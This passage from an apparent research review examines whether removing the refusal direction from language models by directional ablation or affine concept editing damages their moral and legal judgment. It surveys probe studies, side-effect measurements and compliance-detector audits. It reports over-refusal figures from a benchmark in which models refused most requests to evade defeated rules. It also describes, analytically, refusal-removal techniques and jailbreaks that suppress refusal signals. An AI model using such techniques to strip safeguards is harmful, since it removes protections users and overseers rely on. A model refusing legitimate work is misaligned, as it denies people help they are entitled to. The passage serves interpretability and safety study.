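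The test also adds the refusal direction, whereas the question about norms concerns deleting it. In an experiment closer to deletion, they fine-tuned models on examples of compliance until the models accepted harmful instructions, and then checked the activations again. The fine-tuning had minimal impact on the models' internal judgment of harmfulness. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, also suppressed the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. These results are good evidence that a model can lose refusal and still represent harm, although neither fine-tuning nor jailbreaking is directional ablation.

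*SafeDepth* (2026), a paper on varying how much computation a model spends on each token, similarly reports that 62 of 200 harmful prompts had an internal score on the dangerous side but still led to a harmful answer. Reblitz-Richardson also found harm and refusal to be separate in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, where the cosine between the two directions was 0.16. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the judgments of Qwen2.5-14B and 23% of those of Llama-3.1-8B, so it affects what these models say about harm but is far from fully determining it.

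Later work suggests that the separation is less clear. *HARC* (2026) compared the refusal and harm directions at different depths and found that they diverge only in certain layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they differ most in the late layers. A cosine measured at one depth may therefore poorly predict the effect of an edit applied throughout the network. Where the two directions overlap, deleting refusal could also delete part of the harm signal.

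The second problem is how researchers estimate the harm direction. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector called Latent Guard, which on Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reproduced the detector on 15 models and found no advantage over checking whether the model refuses, when both methods had the same false-alarm rate. The detector is trained on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so harm and refusal coincide in its training examples. Adding harmful requests that the model answered should separate the two, but aligned models answer almost none of the standard ones. In 14 of the 15 models, refused requests still made up at least 95% of the harmful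 examples after this addition.

This weakens the claim that Latent Guard detects harm independently of refusal. It weakens the evidence from the grouping of activations less, because that evidence came from cases in which the model had answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

### Refusing to help people evade bad rules

All of the experiments on activations concern harm. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) comes closer to norms by testing how models respond when somebody wants to break a rule that does not deserve to be followed. A language model wrote the 1,290 requests for help used in the study, and automated checks filtered them. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords, employers and families. About a fifth of the cases involved governments or international bodies, so the study is mostly about rules other than law.

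Pattison and colleagues call a rule "defeated" when something undermines the case for obeying it, and they sort the reasons into four defeat families. Another 209 of the cases are controls, where the rule is sound and a model should refuse to help evade it. The controls show whether a model distinguishes good rules from bad ones or just refuses a lot. The examples below are the ones Pattison and colleagues use to explain the categories.

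| Group | Why the rule fails | Example | Responses that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | It doesn't | A speed limit near a school | 4% |
| Illegitimate authority | Whoever imposed it had no right to | A flight attendant orders a passenger to delete photos that the airline allows | 33% |
| Content defeat | What it requires is wrong or pointless | Every household pays the same for a pool that only the richer ones can use | 24% |
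| Application defeat | Its enforcement is unfair | A new tax rule applies to income earned before it existed | 24% |
| Justified exception | The rule is sound, but this person has good reason to break it | A hiker crosses private land because floods have closed the only trail | 23% |

They collected responses from 18 model configurations across seven families, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. GPT-5.4 classified each response without being told which model had written it. A response counted as help only if the user could act on it. Sympathy, general information and advice to see a lawyer counted as refusal. By this standard, models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade defeated rules.

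In 57.5% of responses to these requests, the model nevertheless discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. The figure was almost the same among refusals (56.5%), but 4.5% for controls. Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusal is decoupled from the capacity for normative reasoning. The separation view would easily explain this pattern, since a model could recognise the defect in a rule while its refusal mechanism responded to something cruder.

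The 57.5% figure is probably too high. Two human reviewers checked 200 classifications and found engagement with the rule's defect less often than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.4 was much more reliable when it found no engagement, matching the reviewers' consensus in 96% of those cases.

Some of the refusals might also have been justified for reasons other than the rule. More than half of the requests called for knowledge with other dangerous uses, such as how to bypass a lock or an alarm. Pattison and colleagues therefore looked separately at the remaining requests. Models helped with 40.4% of those involving a defeated rule, compared with 7.1% of the controls. They still refused most of the time, but they were clearly responding to something about the rule.

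The models also differed widely. Across all requests, Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of those involving defeated rules but also with 33.5% of controls, so it was more permissive than discerning. GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning turned off, helped with only 7.7% and 0.5%, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the sharpest distinction when no dangerous knowledge was involved, helping with 64.3% of defeated-rule requests and 4.3% of controls, so its refusals depend at least partly on whether a rule is legitimate.

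Averaged over the 18 configurations, only about 14% of responses to defeated rules were blind refusals in the strict sense, meaning that the model refused without examining the rule or mentioning a separate harm. The true share could be higher, because GPT-5.4 tended to identify separate harms where the reviewers did not.

### Whether separate behaviour means separate representations

Pattison and colleagues did not measure activations, and their results are compatible with very different mechanisms. Alarming words might trigger refusal regardless of any norms. Alternatively, the model might infer both that the user wants to break a rule and that the rule is unjust, but refuse based only on the first inference. The rule's legitimacy would not affect refusal in either case, but in the second, refusal would depend directly on recognising a violation, which is close to what this report calls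 rule application.

The study's design makes the second possibility hard to rule out. Nearly every request, including the controls, asks for help breaking a rule, and many ask for help breaking the law. The instructions for one of the automated checks include the sentence "Illegality is the point of the benchmark." A model that refused whenever it detected a broken rule would have a high refusal rate on both defeated rules and controls, much as several of these models did. Distinguishing this from a reaction to alarming words would require requests whose wording stayed the same while a change in the rule made the conduct permissible.

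Third, the models may have weighed the defect in the rule against other considerations. In one case, a youth counsellor at a church asked how to delete a record revealing that a boy was gay, because church elders would tell the boy's violent father. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted that the counsellor was trying to protect the boy, but refused because deleting the record might break record-keeping laws and remove documentation that could later protect the boy. The decision is debatable, but the refusal drew on legal knowledge, so it is not an example of refusal overriding normative reasoning.

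Refusal rates are also a poor measure of what a model knows. *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts* tested ten models on illicit requests under Chinese and US law. In the Chinese part, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided helping at nearly the same rate (82.7% and 82.2% of cases), but Gemini gave responsible warnings or guidance in 82.9% of cases and Llama in only 0.7%. A bare refusal is not evidence that a model either knows or doesn't know the relevant law. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues more generally that refusal rates can't distinguish a damaged representation from an intact one that the model fails to use.

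Defenders of the separation view can accept that refusal depends on recognising broken rules, because that recognition may not depend on refusal. Ablation could stop a model from acting on its recognition that a request is illegal without affecting the recognition, just as disconnecting a smoke alarm's siren leaves its sensor working. The fine-tuning experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this reply, because the models stopped refusing but still registered harm. OLMo-3's moral accuracy also supports it, since it hardly changed after ablation.

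The reply works only if ablation removes refusal without impairing the model's ability to recognize harm, and a finding by Arditi and colleagues casts doubt on this. They took the refusal directions from four chat models and looked for them in the corresponding base models, which do not refuse harmful requests. The base models' activations already aligned closely with the direction on harmful instructions and much less on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues infer that later training repurposes an existing direction for refusal. Ablation therefore deletes a direction that was present before the model learned to refuse, and they acknowledge that this direction could represent a concept such as harm or danger.

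So the simplest version of the view, in which training adds a new direction solely for refusal, is probably wrong. A more careful version is still possible. The direction may have carried a rough signal of danger in the base model while more specific knowledge of norms lay elsewhere, and later training may have strengthened the direction's connection to refusal. This version fits a comparison in *harmfulness directions in olmo*, where harm directions taken from late in pretraining modestly affected the finished chat model's behaviour and directions taken from any stage of later training affected it much more. But if refusal grew out of a signal the model already used to judge conduct, deleting the direction could still do some damage, and the amount may vary between models. In one of the four models that Reblitz-Richardson compared, refusal drew on broad moral content and not just on harm.

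The two kinds of evidence also come from different models, since none of the 18 configurations in *Blind Refusal* is among the models in which Arditi and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues located directions. Nobody has shown that a model which criticises an unjust rule and then refuses would make the same criticism after ablation. For legal rules, defenders of the separation would need to show that an ablated model still changes its verdict when the storage limit in the data-protection example rises from ninety days to five hundred, which a model could fail to do even if it passed every test of harm described here.

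## The case that refusal and normative judgment share representations

To refuse the right requests, a model has to distinguish hiding income from reporting it and make thousands of similar distinctions. Deciding whether someone in a story acted wrongly is a similar task. Training could produce a separate mechanism for each task, but a network with limited capacity may use one for both. If it does, deleting the refusal direction would also remove something the model uses to judge conduct.

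The way researchers find the refusal direction makes shared representations more plausible. They take the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, which picks up everything that differs on average between the two groups. Besides being refused more often, harmful requests on average involve more danger, victims, malice and crime. Arditi and colleagues found that the direction already exists in base models, which fits the idea that it represents more than refusal, because a base model has no refusals for it to control.

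The view would also explain the small losses on standard benchmarks. Arithmetic and school science require little judgment of conduct, so the average score on such tests would barely change even if moral judgment became much worse. If the view is correct, ablation should have a small effect on reasoning and a large one on judgments about what people do. A model that has lost a signal of wrongness should also approve of more wrongful acts, but it shouldn't condemn more innocent ones.

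### Side effects in seven areas

Siu and colleagues edited the chat versions of three open models: Google's Gemma-2-2B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. One set of edits suppressed refusal, and others aimed to reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements) or social bias. They then looked for uneven side effects with 17 data sets covering seven areas of behaviour.

The table shows how scores in the other six areas changed when the edits targeted refusal. The total change is the entanglement score defined in the first section, computed over the models and editing methods and given in percentage points. The harmful part counts only scores that got worse, and the beneficial part counts only scores that improved. The squares of these two parts add up to the square of the total.

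| Area | What the tests measure | Total change | Harmful part | Beneficial part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, favouring the developer's brand, posing as human, prolonging conversations | 12.9 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Normative judgment | Choosing the moral answer to a dilemma | 9.7 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Epistemic integrity | Believing common misconceptions, distorting a text while rewriting it | 6.6 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
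| Hallucination | Contradicting a supplied text, inventing facts | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Bias | Relying on stereotypes, agreeing with toxic statements about social groups | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning | School science and expert-level questions | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Normative judgment changed about ten times as much as reasoning, and nearly all of the change was for the worse. If Siu and colleagues had tested only reasoning, they would have concluded that the edits had almost no side effects. The normative row contains no legal questions. It covers only commonsense morality, because they left out a test of political opinions that has no correct answers.

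Sycophancy here means being even slightly dishonest to reinforce what a user already believes. Suppressing refusal consistently made it worse. GPT-4o judged the replies, and it agrees well but not perfectly with human judges on this kind of task (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Siu and colleagues therefore advise reading the social scores as trends.

Some side effects were improvements, which a general loss of competence would not produce. Directional ablation made both Llama and Qwen less likely to distort a user's text when rewriting it, which helps explain the large beneficial part of the change in epistemic integrity.

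### Five ways to edit refusal

The averages in the table combine five methods. One is directional ablation, which sets an activation's score along the refusal direction r to zero. Affine concept editing (ACE) sets it to the average score for harmless requests instead:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r + (r \cdot \mu_0)\,r$$

where μ₀ is the average activation for harmless requests. ACE should be gentler on a model's later layers, because it gives them a value they often encountered in training.

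The other three methods add a multiple of a direction to the activation. Contrastive activation addition gets its direction from multiple-choice versions of the prompts. Principal component analysis uses the direction along which activations vary most, and linear artificial tomography does the same with differences between randomly paired activations.

These three methods barely affected refusal. They scored at most 0.07 on the harmful requests that Siu and colleagues used to choose their settings, where 1 would mean that the model gave a harmful answer every time. Directional ablation scored 0.80 in Llama and 0.78 in Qwen, and ACE scored between 0.54 and 0.65 in the three models. The 9.7-point change in moral judgment is therefore an average over some edits that removed refusal and many that did not. If the ineffective edits also did not change moral judgment, the effective ones must have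 changed it by considerably more than 9.7 points on average.

### The filter for side effects

Siu and colleagues also took a precaution against crude edits. Before using a direction, they measured how much the edit changed the model's predictions on everyday instructions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here p(t) is the probability that the original model gives to token t as the next token, and q(t) is the probability after the edit. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. They rejected any edit whose average divergence exceeded 0.1. For example, if the original model gives two possible tokens a 50% chance each, an edit that changes these to 70% and 30% has a divergence of 0.087 and passes, while one that changes them to 72% and 28% has a divergence of 0.108 and fails.

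Without the filter, side effects grew sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. In Gemma, the filter rejected every candidate for directional ablation of refusal, so Gemma's results come from the other four methods.

But the filter checks only the next token after everyday instructions. An edit could pass it and still badly damage moral judgment, because the selection used none of the 750 moral dilemmas in the final test. The filter that Arditi and colleagues used has the same limitation.

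As another precaution, Siu and colleagues applied the edit only when a prompt's activations resembled those of harmful requests. This removed as much refusal as the unfiltered edits did, with side effects closer to those of the filtered ones. The method avoids damage by leaving most other prompts unedited, so it can't show whether refusal and moral judgment share a representation.

### Why Llama lost moral accuracy and Qwen did not

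The losses differed greatly between models. Suppressing refusal severely reduced Llama's scores on commonsense morality and explicit bias (agreement with toxic statements about social groups), but had negligible effects on both in Qwen. Across all the edits, including those aimed at hallucination and bias, the worst-affected area changed by more than 10% in Llama and by around 5% in the other two models.

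Qwen stopped refusing most harmful requests but could still choose the moral answer to a dilemma, so refusal and moral judgment do not have to share a representation. Siu and colleagues conclude that removing refusal need not make a model more toxic or immoral. Defenders of the sharing view can reply that models organise the same abilities differently, and that Llama has one representation for both while Qwen has two.

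This reply assumes that Llama's loss came from something specific to refusal, but other results in the same study cast doubt on that. Refusal edits changed moral accuracy by 9.7 points, but edits unrelated to refusal also changed it, by 6.9 points when they were meant to reduce hallucination and by 3.4 when they were meant to reduce bias. The results for sycophancy and the other social behaviours are better evidence of a specific link, since refusal edits changed those behaviours by 12.9 points and the other two kinds of edit changed them by only about 4.

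Llama's moral answers also seem unusually easy to change. When Siu and colleagues tried to improve moral judgment, Llama's score rose by up to 21.2%, Gemma's rose moderately and Qwen's barely changed. Qwen may therefore have kept its moral accuracy because edits of this kind hardly affect its answers, regardless of what its refusal direction contains.

The attempt to improve Llama's morality produced another result that is hard to reconcile with the sharing view. Two of the methods that raised its moral score also made it more biased, in its use of stereotypes and in its agreement with toxic statements. If one evaluative signal supported all these judgments, strengthening it should have improved them all.

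Part of Llama's loss could be a change in how it writes its answers. The morality test counted any output without a valid choice as wrong. Across 25 edits and 18,750 answers, Llama gave no valid choice 644 times, while Qwen always gave one. The published total doesn't show how these failures were distributed across the edits. If they were spread evenly, they would affect only 3.4% of the answers and could explain little of the loss. If they all came from the five edits that targeted refusal, they would affect 17% of those answers, enough to account for a severe loss.

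The same problem arose in a test of political opinions, where Llama failed to give a valid choice on two-thirds of the questions. Siu and colleagues therefore rescored that test by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. Rescoring the moral dilemmas the same way would show how much of Llama's loss remained.

### Decisions with nothing to refuse

Refusals can distort a test of moral judgment. Suppose a model declines to answer 10 of 100 dilemmas and gets 80 of the others right. If ablation makes it answer the remaining 10 and it guesses half correctly, its score rises from 80% to 85% although its moral judgment is no better. A researcher can avoid this by choosing a task that the original model never refuses. Any change in its score after ablation is then a side effect, since there were no refusals to remove.

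Aleksander Fafuła, an independent researcher, used such a task in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (July 2026). A model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a share's price would rise or fall. Fafuła collected five predictions per week for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. He tested the original and edited versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, which gave 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 in total.

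Both versions of a model received the same analysts' reports, debate transcript and instructions. Weekly price movements are close to random, and none of the models showed any skill at predicting them. A consistent difference between the two versions therefore reflects a change in inclination.

| Measure | Change in Gemma | Change in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
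| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Predictions that look only one week ahead | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

The rise in optimism is well supported. Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data, and the 95% confidence intervals are 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. A rising market can't explain it, because both versions of each model were tested on the same market and the gap between them also appeared in weeks when the market fell.

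The other results need more caution. Gemma's confidence fell by less than one point on a hundred-point scale, so the reversal between the two models comes mainly from a large rise in Qwen's confidence. Fafuła had also planned to fix his list of uncertainty words before the run but compiled it afterward, so he labels that result exploratory.

He discarded the results of his first run with the edited Gemma because an outdated template had garbled the model's instructions, then repeated the run with the correct template. If he had not checked the exact text each model received, he would have attributed some of the template's effects to the removal of refusal.

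A general signal of badness would explain the optimism fairly well. If the refusal direction signals that something may go wrong, deleting it should make a company's future look brighter and a harmful request look more acceptable. The decline in words about risk and doubt also fits this explanation. Why removing such a signal would greatly raise Qwen's confidence but slightly lower Gemma's is less clear.

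But the same result weakens the argument that a drop in moral accuracy shows that refusal and moral judgment share moral content. If ablation can change answers by 12 points on a non-normative question, such as whether a share price will rise, it can presumably change answers to moral dilemmas without affecting anything specifically moral.

Fafuła rejects the simpler explanation that the edited models just speak more freely. He points out that the original models had not refused, and that a general loss of inhibition should have raised confidence in both families. This is a good argument against the idea that ablation released hidden opinions. But a model can hedge without refusing, and its activations can have a component along the refusal direction that is too weak to cause a refusal. Training a model to decline dangerous requests may also teach it to sound careful about investments. Removing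 that caution would still be a side effect, but it would affect the model's tone more than its judgment.

The edited models are also a less exact test than laboratory ablation. Both came from a single supplier whose full procedure is not public, so the edit may have involved more than deleting one direction. Fafuła tested only one task, in Polish. He suggests that distinguishing optimism from a general tendency to be positive or agreeable would require testing a set of decisions outside finance.

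### Losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, seem to lose more capability under ablation than ordinary chat models do. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested four open models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. Deleting a refusal direction typically reduced their scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of their original value, so a model that started at 60% would fall to between 57% and 42%. Ablation also removed refusal less reliably than in ordinary chat models. They conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general capabilities less cleanly in reasoning models.

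This result seriously qualifies the earlier finding of minimal damage, and Arditi co-wrote both papers. It is weaker evidence for shared normative content, because the losses appeared in tests of general reasoning, not specifically in judgments of conduct. If refusal and normative judgment share representations, general reasoning should be mostly spared, as it was in the study by Siu and colleagues. However, the models in that study had to answer without reasoning first and usually produced a single letter.

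Long chains of thought could turn a small disturbance into a large loss. If an edit caused a fatal mistake in one step in a thousand, a model that answers in a single step would hardly be affected. But a 200-step solution would avoid such a mistake only 82% of the time, so the model would lose 18% of its correct answers. These numbers are invented, but they show how damage within the measured range could arise without any link between refusal and norms.

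The training of one of the four models, GPT-OSS-20B, gives a more direct reason to expect shared representations. OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall written safety policies and reason about whether a request violates them. When asked about equipping a clandestine drug laboratory, the original model cited a policy on illicit behaviour in its chain of thought before refusing, so its refusals can involve stating a rule and applying it to a case.

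A refusal direction computed from such chains of thought could therefore include part of the difference between finding a violation and finding none. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one version of their direction from the chain of thought and another from the end of the prompt. In their example of an edited GPT-OSS, the chain of thought no longer cited the policy, but it still mentioned the need to be careful about legalities and described the request as sounding clandestine before the model complied. Some sensitivity to illegality evidently survived, though we can't tell from one example how much.

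### What side effects can and cannot establish

A fall in moral accuracy can mean that a model has become worse at telling right from wrong, or only that it has become more lenient. Suppose a model correctly judges 80 of 100 wrongful acts and 80 of 100 acceptable ones. An edit that damages its judgment might reduce both scores to 70. An edit that makes it more lenient might reduce its score on wrongful acts to 44 and raise its score on acceptable ones to 97. In both cases, overall accuracy falls from 80% to about 70%.

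The lenient model in this example ranks acts from worse to better exactly as well as the original. The figures assume that the scores for wrongful and acceptable acts are normally distributed with equal spread, and that the edit lowers every score by one standard deviation. Lowering the cut-off by the same amount would restore the original accuracy. Siu and colleagues report no such breakdown of the errors on their morality test, so their results are compatible with either kind of change.

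If refusal and normative judgment share a general signal of badness, removing it by ablation should make the model more lenient. But a model that has only become more agreeable would also be more lenient, because it would approve of more of the conduct users describe. The rise in sycophancy makes this explanation plausible. Distinguishing the two explanations would require dilemmas in which agreeing with the user means condemning someone, such as a complaint about a dishonest landlord.

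The two studies that measured side effects outside reasoning ruled out different explanations:

| Possible explanation | Siu and colleagues | *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of general competence | Reasoning scores hardly changed | Every output had the required format, and other checks of instruction-following changed little |
| Damage that any edit of similar size would do | They compared edits with other aims, but not random directions | No comparison edit |
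| Fewer refusals on the test itself | Not separated from changes in judgment | The original models never refused |
| A change in answer format | They counted invalid answers, but only in total for the morality test | Every decision was valid |
| A change in tone or outlook | Not separated from changes in judgment | Measured in the wording, but only for financial decisions |

Stable reasoning scores are good but incomplete evidence against general damage. The tests include school science questions, on which a damaged model would have room to score lower. But on an added test of long documents, Llama scored 26.1% before any edit, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the lack of a drop on that test means very little.

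The most important missing control is the deletion of a random direction. If that reduced moral accuracy as much as deleting the refusal direction did, the loss would not be evidence about refusal. Reblitz-Richardson's ablation experiment on Llama includes this comparison. Even if the loss were specific to the refusal direction, it could come from the direction's content or from the way ablation removes it. In Qwen, ACE removed about twice as much refusal per unit of side effects as directional ablation did (ratios of 9.4 and 4.5), and in Llama it had a smaller advantage (7.7 and 6.5). This suggests that some of the damage was avoidable, though the comparison isn't exact because ablation edits activations throughout the network and ACE edits them at one point.

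The difference between leniency and damaged judgment would matter for legal advice. A model that had only become lenient might call an abusive tax shelter lawful, but would still rate the shelter as more doubtful than an ordinary deduction. A model that had lost its knowledge of the rules would make mistakes in both directions, and might also warn a taxpayer against a deduction that the law plainly allows.

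## The case that probes have not yet found a representation of legal rules

Testing whether ablation damages a model's knowledge of a rule requires a measurement that gets worse when the model loses that knowledge. A compliance probe, trained to separate lawful from unlawful conduct, looks suitable. A researcher would delete the refusal direction and check whether the probe still works.

Sceptics argue that this test can't answer the question because existing probes respond to a general impression that somebody did something wrong. Such a probe would give a company that kept data for four hundred days the same score whether the limit was ninety days or five hundred. After ablation, the probe could perform worse because the model had lost that impression, even if it kept every rule. It could also perform just as well if the model had lost the rules but kept the impression. Sceptics can accept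 that language models know a great deal of law while holding that nobody has found where the models represent it.

### Scores that do not depend on the rule

The main evidence comes from *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an August 2026 audit by Sadhu and colleagues. The audit used cases from OmniCompliance, a collection based on regulatory enforcement. Each case pairs a written rule with a description of what somebody did. The cases covered 20 domains, including the GDPR, the EU AI Act, US health-privacy law, anti-money-laundering rules and the policies of platforms such as Reddit. The researchers first deleted a field that stated the outcome, such as a fine of €725,000. For each domain, they then calculated a compliance direction in Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, and used it to score new cases by their last-token activations.

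They measured accuracy with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen compliant case gets a higher compliance score than a randomly chosen violation. If two compliant cases score 3 and 1 and two violations score 2 and 0, the compliant case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

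The average AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule in the text and 0.955 with no rule, a different rule from the same domain, or a rule from another domain. None of the 20 domains showed a statistically significant drop. Deleting the case and keeping the rule reduced the average to 0.563, so the test can detect a loss of relevant information. Four larger models gave nearly the same result, except that each of the two Qwen models had small but significant drops in two domains.

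Sadhu and colleagues call this failure rule blindness, meaning that a detector's verdict stays the same when somebody deletes or replaces the governing rule. A rule-blind detector can still be highly accurate because the wording used to describe violations tends to suggest wrongdoing even without the rule. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.931 without the rule. A direction that separates favourable from unfavourable film reviews scored 0.914 on average, although it came from data unrelated to compliance.

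Part of the 0.952 AUROC also comes from trying 17 layers and keeping the best. Random directions put through the same search averaged 0.714, so the compliance direction's advantage over chance was 0.238, rather than the 0.452 obtained by comparing it with 0.5. Before the experiments, the researchers had defined success as significantly beating the best simple baseline in at least 12 domains, and the direction did so in 11.

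The direction's classifications also depend heavily on how the text ends. Adding one sentence in the style of a compliant organisation to the end of a case reversed the classification of 72.4% of the violations the direction had detected. Reordering the text to end with the rule instead of the case reduced the AUROC to 0.668. A probe that reads only the last token could therefore miss information the model holds elsewhere.

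The models' answers also change little when the rule is removed or altered. In the follow-up *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu and colleagues asked five models for verdicts on nearly 4,000 cases from the same 20 domains. The four general-purpose models were right 90.3% to 91.9% of the time with the rule and 87.5% to 91.6% without it. Across all five models, deleting the rule changed 5.3% of verdicts, replacing it with a rule from another domain changed 8.2%, and changing "must" to "must not" changed 7.0%. In the four general-purpose models, these edits moved activations along the compliance direction by only 13% to 23% of their usual score.

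This doesn't establish that the models ignore rules in general. The prompts cut each rule off after 300 characters, so some may have left out the decisive clause. Rules also mattered more in ContractNLI, a data set in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a contract. There the statement served as the rule, and the same kinds of edits changed 31.8% of verdicts from Llama-3.3-70B, which was 78.6% accurate on the unedited cases. Many enforcement cases may be too easy to show whether a model can apply a rule.

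Probes for harm have a similar weakness. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested five probes trained to separate broadly harmful requests from harmless ones. Their AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on that task, but fell to 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests with the same topic and similar framing. With their original cut-offs, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in these pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The probes could still partly distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, but much of their original accuracy evidently came from topic. The usual refusal direction is derived from the same kind of broad contrast, so it may partly track topic too.

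### Crossing two rules with two scenarios

A better test keeps the scenario fixed and changes the rule so that the correct answer changes. Sadhu and colleagues first tried this with 208 pairs, each combining one scenario with a permissive rule and a prohibitive one. The existing compliance direction scored 0.502, about chance. A new probe trained on these pairs reached 0.874, but it could have done so by detecting only whether the rule sounded permissive, without using the scenario.

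They therefore built a benchmark that crosses two rules with two scenarios. In one example, a bank may carry out simplified customer checks for a dormant account if the balance is low enough. Rule A sets the limit at $1,000 for retail accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones, and Rule B swaps these limits. Both accounts in the example hold $2,500.

| Rule | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
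|---|---|---|
| A: retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| B: retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each answer, so neither predicts the answer by itself. Adding the two kinds of evidence doesn't help either. Suppose a detector gives each rule a score a and each scenario a score b, and then adds them. The two violations and the two compliant cases always have the same total:

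$$[a(A)+b(\text{retail})]+[a(B)+b(\text{inst.})]=[a(A)+b(\text{inst.})]+[a(B)+b(\text{retail})]$$

No cut-off can separate the two violations from the two compliant cases, because both pairs have the same total. A linear probe can classify all four cases correctly only if the model has already combined the rule with the scenario in its activations. Unlike ordinary compliance data, the benchmark therefore tests whether the model applies the rule.

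The full benchmark has 200 of these quadruples, from eight domains. A numerical comparison determines every answer, so no human or model has to judge it. Random guessing would get all four answers right in 1 of 16 quadruples, or 6.25%. A detector that ignores the rule gives a scenario the same verdict under both rules, so it gets exactly half of the individual answers right but never all four in a quadruple.

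| Detector | AUROC | Quadruples fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Existing compliance direction, in three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Two general safety classifiers | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, a classifier that receives the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answering in one token | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

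Two of these failures are easy to explain, because the general safety classifiers never receive the rule and the existing compliance direction came from data in which the rule was unnecessary. Neither explanation applies to Latent Policy Guard, which was built to apply written policies. In another test, Sadhu and colleagues found that it could usually identify the relevant rule, but its verdict rarely depended on what the rule required. They gave it a list of policies and, for each of the 182 violations it flagged, replaced the violated rule with a permissive counterpart that made the conduct compliant. Only 7.1% of the verdicts changed. With the original rule in place, the classifier had correctly cited that rule's position in the list 91% to 95% of the time.

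The best of the trained probes, which used activations from Qwen3-8B, scored 11.0% (95% confidence interval 7.4% to 16.1%). This is slightly better than chance, which suggests that the model combines the rule and the scenario to a small extent before it starts to answer. All the probes used activations from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may combine the two more reliably.

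Step-by-step reasoning was the only method that worked well, but Sadhu and colleagues tested it on only 40 quadruples, with one prompt and one random seed. The reported 74.4% corresponds to 29 of 39, so one quadruple apparently went unscored. The confidence interval is 58.9% to 85.4%, and even the lower bound is far above chance. Reasoning also gives the model much more computation than answering in one token, so the two methods weren't compared on equal terms. The result shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can solve these problems, but it doesn't show that reasoning aloud is the only way to do it.

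### What compliance probes share with refusal

If a compliance probe mostly detects violations in general, its direction may overlap with the refusal direction even though the probe reveals little about rules. Sadhu and colleagues looked for this overlap by transferring directions between two families of datasets. The compliance family consisted of OmniCompliance and three sets from TRIDENT, which is based on professional codes in finance, law and medicine. The safety family consisted of seven datasets of harmful and harmless text, such as ToxicChat.

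Directions from the compliance family had an average AUROC of only 0.552 on the safety data, and directions from the safety family averaged 0.476 on the compliance data. These averages suggest that the two families have almost nothing in common. If so, it may be possible to remove refusal without affecting judgments of compliance.

The individual scores are less reassuring than the average. The safety direction scored 0.784 on OmniCompliance, which has the most regulatory content of the four compliance sets, but 0.294 on the finance set and 0.314 on the law set. Scores that far below 0.5 mean that it usually ranked the violation as more acceptable. The near-chance average therefore combines substantial overlap on regulatory enforcement with reversals on professional advice. Removing the safety signal could easily lower a model's compliance score on enforcement cases, even if the model still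 knew every rule.

The refusal direction gives a more direct measure of how much generic harmfulness contributes. It scored 0.863 on OmniCompliance without using any compliance labels. But its search covered more options than the compliance direction's search, and random directions given the same options averaged 0.775. Its advantage over random directions is therefore about 0.089, compared with 0.238 for the compliance direction, so generic harmfulness accounts for roughly 37% of the compliance direction's advantage. This estimate is uncertain because the refusal direction beat the random ones significantly in only six to eight of the 20 domains.

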